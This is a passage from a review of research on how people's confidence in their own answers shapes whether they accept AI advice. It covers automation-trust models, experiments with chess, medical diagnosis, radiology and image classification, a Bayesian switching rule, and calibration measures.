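All of this evidence comes from systems well behind the models of late 2026. Newer experiments have collected the ratings needed to test whether initial confidence predicts acceptance, but they haven't reported that test. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) had students consult GPT-5.4, which was right on 66.7% of the tasks, and recorded their confidence before and after. Ren reports a correlation of 0.36 between agreement with the AI and *final* confidence. This positive correlation doesn't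 contradict the negative link with initial confidence, because agreeing with a chatbot may itself make people surer.

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, also had participants rate their confidence before each recommendation. The 81 participants chose a diagnosis for a described patient and then heard a scripted "AI" voice confirm or contradict it. After a contradiction, they changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases, but the paper does not examine whether less confident participants did so more often.

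### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

In the older research on automation, self-confidence was only half of the explanation. John Lee and Neville Moray, who supervised Lee's thesis on the simulated pasteurization plant, argued in papers of 1992 and 1994 that operators compare their trust in a machine with their confidence in doing the job by hand. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, summarise the idea: people whose self-confidence exceeds their trust will often forgo the automation. In a simplified form:

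*use the automation if trust − self-confidence > personal threshold*

The personal threshold allows for operators who give the same ratings but behave differently. Lee followed operators' ratings and choices over many trials while faults appeared in the plant. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controllers. The model also worked in another experiment with different faults, where the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. Confidence alone doesn't account for these percentages, because the biases also contributed.

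Later work partly supports the rule. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran one experiment on managing a warehouse and two on detecting hostile ships. In each, the gap between trust and self-confidence was related to how much people used the automation. How hard people felt they were working also mattered, and the rule leaves this out. A busy person may hand over a task they are confident they could do well.

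Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found that people's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, directed their decision to accept or reject its suggestions.

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence during an artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people each solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw a suggestion from the chess engine Stockfish, and then made a final move. A good suggestion was the best move available, and a bad one was the seventh best, which always left the player at a disadvantage. For half of the participants, the suggestions were good 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last 10. The other half had the period of mostly bad suggestions first.

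After every puzzle, participants learned whether their final move was advantageous. They then answered "How good are you in making good chess moves?" and the same question about the AI, on a five-point scale. The self-ratings measure general self-confidence shaped by the latest result, rather than initial confidence in a particular move. The experiment therefore supports a broader claim than the puzzle study does, namely that people who have come to think less of their own ability accept more suggestions.

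Chong and colleagues also found that participants often blamed themselves for failures caused by the AI. Suppose a chess player gives up a good move for a bad suggestion. The feedback covers only the final move, so the player learns that it was disadvantageous but not whether their first choice would have been better. If they take the failure as a sign that they are bad at chess, their self-confidence falls, they accept the next suggestion more readily, and if the AI is poor, they fail again. Chong and colleagues call this a vicious cycle. Low self-confidence can therefore be a result of accepting bad advice as well as a reason for accepting more.

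The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), which tested the trust-versus-confidence rule directly. Eighty students in Tel Aviv judged whether products were intact or faulty from pictures of bars of different lengths. They first worked alone and rated their confidence in their decisions. They then trained with an automated aid, rated their trust in it, and judged 200 more pictures with its help. The aid was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Working alone, the students performed between the two aids, at the equivalent of roughly 81% correct.

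Students' confidence in working alone had no detectable correlation with any measure of how far they followed the aid. Trust in the aid had a correlation of 0.31 with following its "pass" signals, but did not correlate with following its "sort out" signals. The rule also failed for students with the poor aid. They trusted it less than they trusted themselves, so by the rule they should have ignored it, but they partly followed it and did worse than they had alone.

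This null result is informative but doesn't refute the puzzle study. Each student gave one confidence rating for a block of 60 pictures, so the analysis could only test whether generally confident people followed the aid less, not whether a student followed it less on the pictures they felt sure about. With 80 people, the study also couldn't have detected a correlation weaker than about 0.22. The correlation for trust is hard to interpret because it pools the two aids. Students with the better aid both trusted it more and followed it more, which would produce a correlation even if trust made no difference among students using the same aid.

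The studies therefore give contradictory answers about which kind of confidence matters more. Tamura and colleagues' results support those of Chong and colleagues, since neither general trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted moral reversals. But Tamura and colleagues measured trust as an overall attitude to AI, and a person can distrust AI in general and still find one argument convincing. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* reports that when people requested planning advice from a chatbot, their confidence in themselves and their confidence in the AI were both linked to how much of the advice they used. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023), a review, cites evidence that reliance is also affected by the gap between a person's confidence and the confidence an AI displays in a particular answer. This resembles Lee and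 Moray's rule applied one case at a time. "Self-confidence and not trust" seems too strong as a general law, but the claim that self-confidence matters has better support.

### Weighing the evidence sensibly

Confident people might switch less because they are more often right. Someone who has worked out the answer has less to gain from advice than someone who guessed, so a sensible person would switch less often after working it out, even if they had no attachment to their own opinion.

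In an experiment from *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), people made judgments about images and then saw the choice of another person or an algorithm. They reversed 29.5% of the choices that the adviser disagreed with. They did so more often when the image was hard to judge and when their first choice had been wrong, so they had some sense of when they were likely to be mistaken. *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change* (2024) used a similar set-up with moving dots. It found that confidence predicted changes of mind better than either the difficulty of the display or the correctness of the first answer, so confidence reflects more than how hard the question is.

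The medical and football experiment fits much less well. When participants disagreed with the AI, it was right 62.3% of the time and they were right 37.7%. After seeing the advice, they ended up right in 47.5% of these cases. These rates imply that they followed correct advice about 44% of the time and wrong advice about 46% of the time. They would have done slightly better by switching in the same number of cases chosen at random.

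Confidence strongly predicted who switched in this experiment, but switching did not separate good advice from bad, probably because the participants knew very little. Before any advice, they were right on only 54.7% of the questions, hardly better than guessing between two options, so their confidence had little knowledge to reflect. People guessing a football result from the number of corners and offsides lack the direct sense of clarity that people have when looking at dots or bars, and they may feel sure for reasons unrelated to being right.

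The comparison between the two subjects points the same way:

| Cases where the AI disagreed | Heart disease | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's first answer right | 47% | 31% |
| AI's answer right | 53% | 69% |
| Participant switched | 54% | 38% |

People switched to the AI's advice less often in football than in the medical cases, even though the football advice was much better than their own answers. After adjusting for confidence, the odds of switching were still about 2.7 times as high for the medical cases. Participants had no feedback and no accuracy figures for the AI, so they had little way of noticing how much better its football advice was. But if they were weighing evidence, they badly overestimated their own football answers. Sensible weighing probably explains part of the link between confidence and acceptance in tasks where people can sense their own errors, but it can't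 explain all of it.

### Discounting other people's advice

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people give advice less weight than it deserves. Tamura and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal which found that people typically move only 20 to 30% of the way towards another person's opinion. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but can't see the adviser's, and *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* applies this explanation to AI.

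Wiczorek and Meyer describe an experiment by Harvey and Fischer in which people did not weigh advice sensibly. Novices, people with some training and experts took advice from others at each of the three levels. Novices should have relied almost entirely on expert advice, but they never gave advice a weight of more than about 40%. Experts had little reason to listen to novices, yet they still gave novices' advice a weight of about 20%. Harvey and Fischer thought that people dislike rejecting help completely, perhaps because the adviser means well. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that a similar reluctance led their students to follow an aid that performed worse than they did. The students may have treated the machine as a teammate whose contribution deserved some weight, while also feeling that they ought to contribute themselves.

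People also discount advice from an AI that demonstrably outperforms them. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, by Lee, Cho and colleagues, reports six studies in which people rated the creditworthiness of companies with help from such an AI. The further the AI's rating was from their own, the more people revised their rating, but the smaller the share of the distance they moved. For example, someone might move one notch when the AI is two notches away, and two notches when it is six away. So people gave the advice less relative weight when their own estimates were most likely to be badly wrong.

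Discounting explains why acceptance is low overall, but a fixed discount would lower it equally for confident and unsure people. The link with confidence arises only if people discount advice more as they become surer. The account based on reasons can explain why they would. A person who has thought of several reasons for an answer will feel more confident in it, and will also have more grounds for rejecting advice that comes without reasons.

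If that is right, giving people the AI's reasons should weaken the link. The puzzle study offers a limited test, because some of the AI's answers came with a written argument and others with a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. The link between confidence and switching was about the same for both, but the interval for the difference ran from 0.56 to 1.59, so the study could easily have missed a large effect. In the moral study, every participant read a full argument from five perspectives, and confidence still predicted reversals in the switch dilemma. Hidden reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although no group in that study saw the AI's verdict without the argument.

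### Stable differences between people

Confident people may be more stubborn, more expert or less impressed by machines. If so, we could use the link between confidence and resistance to identify who resists advice, but not to conclude that anyone resists more when they feel sure.

In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, participants varied widely in how readily they switched, even after the analysis accounted for their confidence. Older people and those who scored higher on openness to experience switched less. The other traits measured, including willingness to take risks, loss aversion, and positive or negative attitudes to AI, showed no clear relationship with switching. The link between confidence and switching remained when the model included a separate baseline for each person, so differences in people's general readiness to switch do not fully explain it.

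A more confident group can be easier to persuade, even when the less confident people within each group are the ones who tend to change their minds. In the moral study's switch dilemma, older participants were more confident than younger ones, averaging 3.70 out of 5 against 2.86. They also reversed their decisions more often, at 39% against 23%, although the age difference across both dilemmas could be chance. With confidence and the other measures held constant, the older group's odds of reversing in the switch dilemma were 4.6 times as high, with a very wide interval from 1.4 to 15.5. Age was also confounded with familiarity, since 84% of the younger group had used a chatbot before, compared with 12% of the older group.

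The studies don't all test the same claim. Tamura and colleagues analysed the two dilemmas separately, so each person appears once in each regression and the result only compares different people. Wiczorek and Meyer's null result is also a comparison between people. The puzzle study and *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* have many answers from each person, but each estimates a single coefficient for confidence, which combines the link between confidence and acceptance across people with the link across each person's own answers.

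Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that stable differences between participants can't explain their results, because the same participants heard both confirming and contradicting advice. That argument works for the effect of being contradicted, which the researchers controlled, but not for confidence, which nobody in these experiments assigned at random. The existing data from the puzzle and football experiments would be enough to separate the within-person link between confidence and acceptance from the between-person one.

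## When acting on one's own confidence is right

A user who keeps their own answer because they feel sure of it may be making good use of what they know or may be rejecting better advice. This depends on how often they are right when they feel that sure and how often the AI is right in the same cases.

### The switching rule

Suppose a question has two options. The user is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The chance that only the user is right is *p*(1 − *q*), and the chance that only the AI is right is *q*(1 − *p*). After a disagreement, then:

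*chance that the user is right = p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]*

This falls below one half when *p* − *pq* is smaller than *q* − *pq*, that is, when *p* is smaller than *q*. So the user should switch whenever the AI was more likely than they were to be right. Guo and colleagues base their benchmark for rational reliance on the same idea of choosing the answer with the higher expected score.

A user who follows the rule never switches when their confidence is above the threshold and always switches when it is below, whereas real people gradually switch less often as their confidence rises.

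In the 200-case example, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the user is right on 90% of confident answers and 50% of unsure ones. When the user and the AI disagree, the user's answer has a 69% chance of being right if it was confident (0.18 ÷ 0.26) and a 20% chance if it was unsure (0.10 ÷ 0.50). The user will therefore be right more often by keeping confident answers and giving up unsure ones when the AI disagrees.

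| | Right out of 100 confident cases | Right out of 100 unsure cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 90 | 50 | 70% |
| AI alone | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| User's actual switching | 88 | 68 | 78% |
| Keep when confident, switch when unsure | 90 | 80 | 85% |

The third row assumes that the user's switches are spread evenly over right and wrong answers. The 30 switches on unsure cases then correct 24 errors and introduce 6, while the 5 switches on confident cases cause a net loss of about two right answers. This user rightly switches more when unsure, but still does slightly worse than someone who accepts every AI recommendation. Most of the loss comes from the 20 disagreements in which they felt unsure but kept their answer.

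If the confident answers were right only 70% of the time, with everything else unchanged, a user who kept them and switched whenever unsure would score 75%, which is worse than always accepting the AI's answer. A user who switched at the same rates as before would score 70%. The odds ratio linking confidence to switching would be 0.16 in both versions, so the same link can reflect either useful self-knowledge or stubbornness that lowers accuracy.

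### More options, shared errors and unequal costs

With more than two options, the user and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. If there are 16 options, the user is right half the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and wrong answers are spread evenly, then when they disagree the user is right 17% of the time, the AI 67% and neither 16%. The threshold stays the same, because the choice still depends on whether *p*(1 − *q*) or *q*(1 − *p*) is larger.

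Shared errors don't change the formula for the threshold either, but they do change what *q* means. If the user and the AI are both right with probability *r*, the user alone is right with probability *p* − *r* and the AI alone with probability *q* − *r*, so *r* cancels when we compare them. But *q* must be the AI's accuracy on cases where the user feels this sure, which may differ from its overall accuracy. Suppose the AI in the example is right on 95% of the user's confident cases and 65% of the unsure ones. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, but it is now more accurate than the user in both groups. The user would score 77.5% by keeping only their confident answers and 80% by accepting all of the AI's.

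People and AI systems often make the same errors. In the noisy-image experiments of Tejeda and colleagues, people's confidence in a picture correlated with the network's at 0.28 to 0.47, so pictures that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other. Berger and colleagues looked at cases in which an AI contradicted a person who was right. In 53% of them, a second person working without the AI made the same mistake as the AI.

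Unequal costs do move the threshold. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the rule for a doctor deciding whether to treat or follow up a possible condition:

*act if (chance it is present ÷ chance it is absent) > (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed case)*

A doctor is 90% sure that a patient is healthy, but an AI that is right 80% of the time indicates disease. If disease and health are equally common and equally easy to recognise, the probability of disease is now 31%. If missing the disease is three times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should follow up whenever that probability exceeds 25%. The doctor should therefore follow up with this patient, even though they are still more likely than the AI to be right.

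Penalties from other people can also make it right to keep one's own answer. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) analyses a worker whose evaluator can see when they rely on AI and marks them down for it. Suppose the worker would maximise accuracy by keeping any answer they are more than 80% sure of. If the penalty is worth 10 points of accuracy, the best threshold falls to 70%. An observer who didn't know about the penalty might attribute the worker's behaviour to overconfidence.

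### Calibration and discrimination

The rule takes a probability, but a user has only a feeling of confidence or a number on a scale. The user can put that number straight into the rule if it is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. How much the user could gain by treating confident and unsure cases differently depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

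A common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort answers into groups with similar ratings, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

*expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|*

Suppose the user in the 200-case example rates every confident answer 75 and every unsure one 65. The confident answers are right 90% of the time and the unsure ones 50%, so the error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 15, or 15 points. Both ratings are below the AI's 80% accuracy, so if the user took them at face value, they would always switch and score 80% instead of the possible 85%. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy would not reveal this problem, because both are 70%.

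Researchers often measure discrimination with the *area under the curve*. The curve plots the share of right answers rated above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers rated above it, as the cut-off moves along the confidence scale. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means that it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

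In the example, 90 of the 140 right answers are confident and 50 of the 60 wrong ones are unsure. A random right answer therefore has a higher rating than a random wrong one 54% of the time, and the two tie 40% of the time, which gives an area of 0.74. If only 70% of the confident answers were right, the area would be 0.60. Only the order of the ratings matters, so changing the ratings from 75 and 65 to 99 and 1 would not change the area.

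That is why someone can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Consider two people who are each right 70% of the time and work with an AI that is right 80% of the time:

| | Says 70 every time | Says 100 when right, 90 when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 points | 27 points |
| Area under the curve | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy if they apply the rule to their stated ratings | 80% | 70% |
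| Best accuracy possible using their ratings | 80% | 94% |

The first person can't use their ratings to tell which of their own answers to keep, so they can do no better than accept every AI answer. The second person is worse off if they take their ratings literally, because even a 90 is above the AI's 80% accuracy and they would always keep their own answer. But if they learned to accept the AI's answer whenever they rated their own at 90, they could keep all their right answers and let the AI correct four-fifths of the wrong ones.

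Li and Steyvers (2025) similarly argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that developers can often fix poor calibration in AI confidence scores afterwards by rescaling them, but that better discrimination usually requires changing the model itself.

### The noisy-image experiments

The most favourable evidence about how people apply the rule comes from Tejeda and colleagues, whose participants sorted noisy photographs with help from a weak, medium or strong version of the VGG-19 network. The screen showed all 16 categories, with darker shading for those to which the network assigned a higher probability. Participants weren't told how accurate their version was, but they saw the correct answer after every picture.

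They switched more when their own confidence was low, when the network's confidence was high, and when they had a more accurate version of the network. All three patterns are consistent with the rule.

To test how well these habits worked, the researchers described each advice-taking policy as a table of twelve switching rates, one for each combination of three levels of human confidence and four levels of AI confidence. They held people's unaided answers and ratings fixed and searched for the table that would have produced the highest accuracy. The best tables contained only zeros and ones, as the rule predicts. Compared with randomly generated tables, the participants' average policy ranked at the 97th percentile with the weakest network, the 87th with the middle one and the 92nd with the best.

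Tejeda and colleagues concluded that people used the AI very effectively and came close to the optimal strategy. The ranking is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a policy can beat most random policies without coming close to the best one. In the 200-case example, a policy that beat 90% of random ones would score about 81%, four points below the best. With twelve switching rates to set instead of two, the scores of random policies cluster more tightly around the average, so a high-ranking policy can have even more room for improvement.

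The accuracy figures are more persuasive, at least for the weakest network. It was less accurate than people on average, yet people were more accurate with its help than alone. Accepting all its answers would have made them less accurate, so they must have chosen reasonably well when to follow it. With the other two networks, people were about as accurate as the network itself, which they could have achieved by accepting every answer.

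Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, ran a similar experiment with 132 people and three versions of VGG-19, again worse than, similar to and better than people. They used a much tougher standard, counting a picture as correct if either the person or the network classified it correctly. In the 200-case example, this standard would be 94%, against 85% for the best achievable policy. Nobody could meet it without knowing the answers, but participants came close with all three networks.

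Part of the reason may be that people could lose little accuracy by acting on their own confidence. The person and the network are usually both right on clear pictures and often both wrong on the noisiest ones, so choosing between them matters mainly for pictures in between. The researchers suggest other explanations: people are experts at recognising everyday objects and have a good sense of when they can't, rating their confidence may make them think harder, and the feedback let them learn how good the network was.

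### Tests with other tasks

Li and Steyvers tested the rule in a setting where the AI's reliability varied from one answer to the next. They had 110 people watch moving dots, decide which of four colours was most common and rate their confidence. Participants then saw an answer and a confidence score from one of five simulated AI assistants, and could revise their response. They found out the correct answer after every trial.

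If the AI's confidence score is informative, the user should compare their own chance of being right with the AI's chance on this case. Li and Steyvers calculate the score at which these chances are equal, then derive the accuracy of someone who switches between their own answer and the AI's at exactly that score. The last column below applies their formula to each group's average unaided accuracy.

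| AI's accuracy | Area under the curve for AI's confidence | People alone | People with AI | Following the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People came within about four points of the rule in every group. The comparison makes them look slightly better than they were, because the formula assumes that a person is equally sure of every answer, while real people could also use the variation in their own confidence. In the last row, an AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than most of the more accurate AIs did, because they could use its confidence to judge which answers to accept.

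These favourable results all come from Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, and involve simple visual tasks with immediate feedback. People do worse elsewhere. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI correctly contradicted people in 21% of all cases and wrongly contradicted them in 13%. Never switching would have made people right in 38% of these disagreements, and always switching in 62%. The rates at which people took good and bad advice imply that they ended up right in about 52%.

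Berger and colleagues also compared people of different ability. By the rule, people who do badly alone should take more advice, but the study found no systematic difference in how readily low and high performers took it. The mismatch was most extreme when people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. People alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they had almost no reason to keep their own answers, yet they relied on the AI too little.

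Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, directly examined whether calibration makes a difference. They asked 732 people to state the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Two-thirds of the participants saw an image-recognition model's predictions for half of the photographs. The model was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. The researchers told participants that it was more accurate than the average person but not the best one, and gave no feedback on their answers.

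The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points from 65.5%. Even so, 68% of the people who had its help would have done better by copying its answer every time. Most people were overconfident, with average confidence 10.6 points above average accuracy.

Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points from the AI. More confident people lost most on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people lost most where it was wrong, as the rule would lead us to expect. The researchers measured calibration by comparing each person's average confidence with their average accuracy, which can hide offsetting errors, but they got similar results with other measures. They didn't assign calibration at random, so well-calibrated people may have differed in other ways that helped them use the AI.

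Professionals can also use advice poorly. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from CheXpert, an algorithm that was more accurate than 78% of them. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions, but their average accuracy didn't improve. The predictions improved accuracy when radiologists had been uncertain and reduced it when they had been confident that a condition was absent.

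Someone who weighs evidence correctly does not, on average, become less accurate by seeing more of it. Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explained the results. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and decides it is harmless, and the algorithm then gives a moderate probability of disease because of the same shadow. A radiologist who treats this as new evidence counts the shadow twice and may abandon a correct judgement.

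### What users would need to know

Users need to know the AI's accuracy to apply the rule, but they may have no idea of it without feedback or a published figure. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tested this with AI advisers of low, medium and high quality that helped people detect lies. Participants who had no information about quality switched equally often for all three. Compared with them, informed participants switched less for the low- and medium-quality advisers and about as often for the high-quality one. Both groups might well have known when they felt sure, but only the informed group could compare that confidence with the adviser's quality.

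An overall accuracy figure is still only a rough guide, because the rule depends on the AI's accuracy on cases like the present one. An AI can help by displaying its confidence in each answer, if that confidence tracks its accuracy. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) compared advice about noisy images with and without such a display, using 135 people and three versions of VGG-19.

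The display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best network, which was more accurate than people. With the worst network, which was much less accurate than people, it lowered the odds by 23%, and people switched more often. The worst network also had the largest calibration error, so its display may have led people to follow bad answers. The researchers couldn't confirm this because the networks differed in accuracy as well as calibration.

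Users also need to know how often they themselves are right at each level of confidence. The participants who did best in these studies could learn this because they saw the correct answer after every decision. Outside the laboratory, people often learn the correct answer late or never, and they may hear only about the cases that went wrong. Training may improve people's calibration, but they can't learn from it how accurate the AI is on the cases they find easy or hard.

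When an AI is right 99% of the time on a type of question, users should keep their own answer only if it has a better than 99% chance of being right. Few people can tell from how they feel whether they are 95% or 99.5% likely to be right, so most would do well to accept all of the AI's answers. The main exception is a user who has information that the AI lacks. In the X-ray experiment, patients' clinical histories improved radiologists' assessments, and the algorithm had seen only the images.

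Another approach is to stop asking users to judge the advice. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person, who sees neither answer, settles any disagreement. In their ten datasets, this method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It requires a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases, and it can do worse than simply accepting the AI's answer when the AI is far better than the people. But each person only has to answer the question, without estimating how likely they or the AI are to be right.

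## How AI advice changes the confidence people report

An AI's answer changes how sure people say they are, so a confidence rating given afterwards is partly a result of the advice. The switching rule leaves this out because it treats confidence as something people already have when the answer appears. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* shows that advice can cause a change in confidence. The researchers randomly assigned people to do planning tasks with or without a chatbot's advice, and self-confidence rose more during the task in the group that received it.

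### Agreeing, switching and holding out

The user in the 200-case example is right on 90% of confident answers and 50% of unsure ones, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Suppose the user knows these figures, reports them as confidence ratings and follows the switching rule. If *p* and *q* are again the user's and the AI's chances of being right, with independent errors, then when they agree:

*chance that the shared answer is right = pq ÷ [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]*

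Agreement from the AI therefore raises confidence in an answer from 90% to 97%, or from 50% to 80%. The other two rows of this table come from the formula for disagreements in the previous section.

| What happens | Cases | Initial confidence | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, AI agrees | 74 | 90% | 97% |
| Unsure, AI agrees | 50 | 50% | 80% |
| Confident, AI disagrees, user keeps answer | 26 | 90% | 69% |
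| Unsure, AI disagrees, user switches | 50 | 50% | 80% |

A sensible user becomes more confident when the AI's answer matches theirs, and less confident when it differs and they keep their own. A user who switches to the AI's answer can also end up more confident than before, although the second confidence rating is about a different answer.

Real ratings moved in the same directions in the self-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, where a scripted "AI" voice confirmed or contradicted each diagnosis. Confidence rose by an average of 0.96 points after a confirmation. After a contradiction, it fell by 0.36 points when people kept their diagnosis (176 cases) and was 0.24 points higher when they switched (148 cases). The average change across all contradictions was only −0.09 points because these two changes mostly cancelled out.

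Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take the contrast between 0.96 and −0.09 as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. They also found that people processed advice much faster when it agreed with them. The contrast alone is weak evidence of bias, because the ideal user in the table would show something similar. That user's confidence rises by about 16 points on average after agreement. It also rises by about 13 after disagreement, because most disagreements end in a switch to a better answer. The results for people who kept their diagnosis are better evidence of bias. These people lost much less confidence when the AI disagreed than people gained when it agreed. By contrast, the ideal user loses 21 points by keeping a confident answer after the AI disagrees and gains only 7 when the AI confirms one.

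*Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung, 2021) followed the same steps through about 6,000 pieces of advice. The adviser was a virtual character with a photographed face and a recorded human voice, not an AI. The 24 participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and marked their answer and confidence together on a scale from "certainly left" to "certainly right". The adviser was right about 85% of the time on easy pictures and 75% on hard ones. Participants learned after each trial whether their final answer was right.

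Confidence rose on average when the adviser agreed and fell when the adviser disagreed. After a disagreement, people often left their rating unchanged, or kept their answer and lowered the rating a little. When they switched, they typically reported the lowest possible confidence in the new answer, however sure they had been of the old one. That is too low for someone who had been guessing at 50% confidence, who should be 80% sure after switching to the answer of an adviser with 80% accuracy.

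The people who switched diagnoses, by contrast, ended up about as sure of the AI's answer as they had been of their own. Some of this difference may arise because the dot experiment put left and right answers on one scale, so the smallest movement that counted as a switch ended at minimal confidence.

Pescetelli and colleagues compared the ratings with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, which the formulas above use. They expected advice to have the most effect on people who were unsure. After disagreements, however, average confidence fell furthest among people who had been most confident, partly because they had more of the scale to cross when they switched answers. This departs from the rule less than it seems to. With an adviser who is right 80% of the time, confidence in the original answer should fall by 30 points from a start of 50%,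 by 33 from 70% and by 21 from 90%, so the effect should weaken clearly only near the top of the scale. People also responded more strongly to advice they had paid for than to free advice from the same adviser, which is harder to defend as rational because both were equally reliable.

### Why the sign changes with timing

The ideal user and the AI disagree on 76 cases. In these cases, the link between confidence and switching reverses depending on when the user rates their confidence:

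| | Answers kept (26) | Answers switched (50) | Difference for switched answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial confidence | 90% | 50% | 40 points lower |
| Final confidence | 69% | 80% | 11 points higher |
| Average of the two | 80% | 65% | 15 points lower |

The user switched because they were unsure, then became more confident because the new answer was more likely to be right. Both links are real, and neither involves a mistake. Averaging the two confidence ratings would give a moderate negative link between confidence and acceptance, which wouldn't describe how the user felt either when deciding or afterwards. Pooling studies that asked about confidence at different times has the same flaw, because the result depends on how many asked early.

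Agreement with the AI has an even stronger positive link with final confidence, because it includes the cases where the AI confirmed the user's first answer. Across all 200 cases, final confidence averages 87% for answers that match the AI's and 69% for those that don't.

That is how the negative link with initial confidence in the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues can coexist with the positive link with final confidence that Ren found. In the planning study, people who began with more confidence in their own planning used less of the chatbot's advice, but those who used more of it gained more confidence in both themselves and the chatbot. That gain did not detectably depend on how confident they had been at the start.

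Accepting AI advice does not always go with higher final confidence, because final confidence partly reflects initial confidence. In the dot experiment, people switched in 54% of disagreements when their initial confidence was in the lowest quarter of their ratings, and in 11% when it was in the highest quarter. Those who switched then reported minimal confidence, so switching was associated with low confidence both before and after the advice.

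*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) gives another exception. Among 16 people who used an AI scheduling tool without explanations, those who were more confident in their decisions had accepted fewer of its suggestions (correlation −0.67). This compares different people, so it may only mean that planners who are generally sure of themselves accept less help. Those planners can remain the most confident even if advice raises everyone's confidence.

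### Confidence in answers made alone

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI's confidence also affects how sure people are of their own answers to later questions. They had 270 people in the United States make three blocks of 40 predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. They marked their answer and their confidence, from 51% to 100%, on a single slider.

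Participants worked alone in the first and third blocks. In the second, they gave their own answer and confidence, then saw the prediction and confidence of a random forest, an older machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The researchers chose questions on which the model was 80% accurate and had an average confidence of 80.4%, so its confidence roughly matched its accuracy overall. Half the participants learned the correct answer after every question.

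For each block, Li and colleagues measured the gap between a participant's average confidence in their own answers and the AI's 80.4%. In the second block, participants rated their confidence on each question before they saw the AI's answer to it, so any influence had to come from earlier questions.

| Change in the gap since the first block, in standard deviations | With the AI (block 2) | Alone again (block 3) |
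|---|---|---|
| All participants | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| Not told the correct answers | −0.53 | −0.41 |
| Told the correct answers | −0.32 | −0.18 |

Participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it when they no longer had the AI. The shift was smaller among people who learned the correct answers, and their shift in the third block (−0.18) could have been due to chance. Participants answered only 64% of questions correctly on their own, so learning the correct answers gave them a reason to be less confident than the AI.

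The experiment also compared three ways of combining the participant's answers with the AI's. In the first, the AI gave advice and the participant made the final decision. In the second, a rule picked whichever answer was given with more confidence. In the third, the AI decided everything while the participant watched. Li and colleagues found no detectable difference between these arrangements, so watching the AI may be enough to produce the effect.

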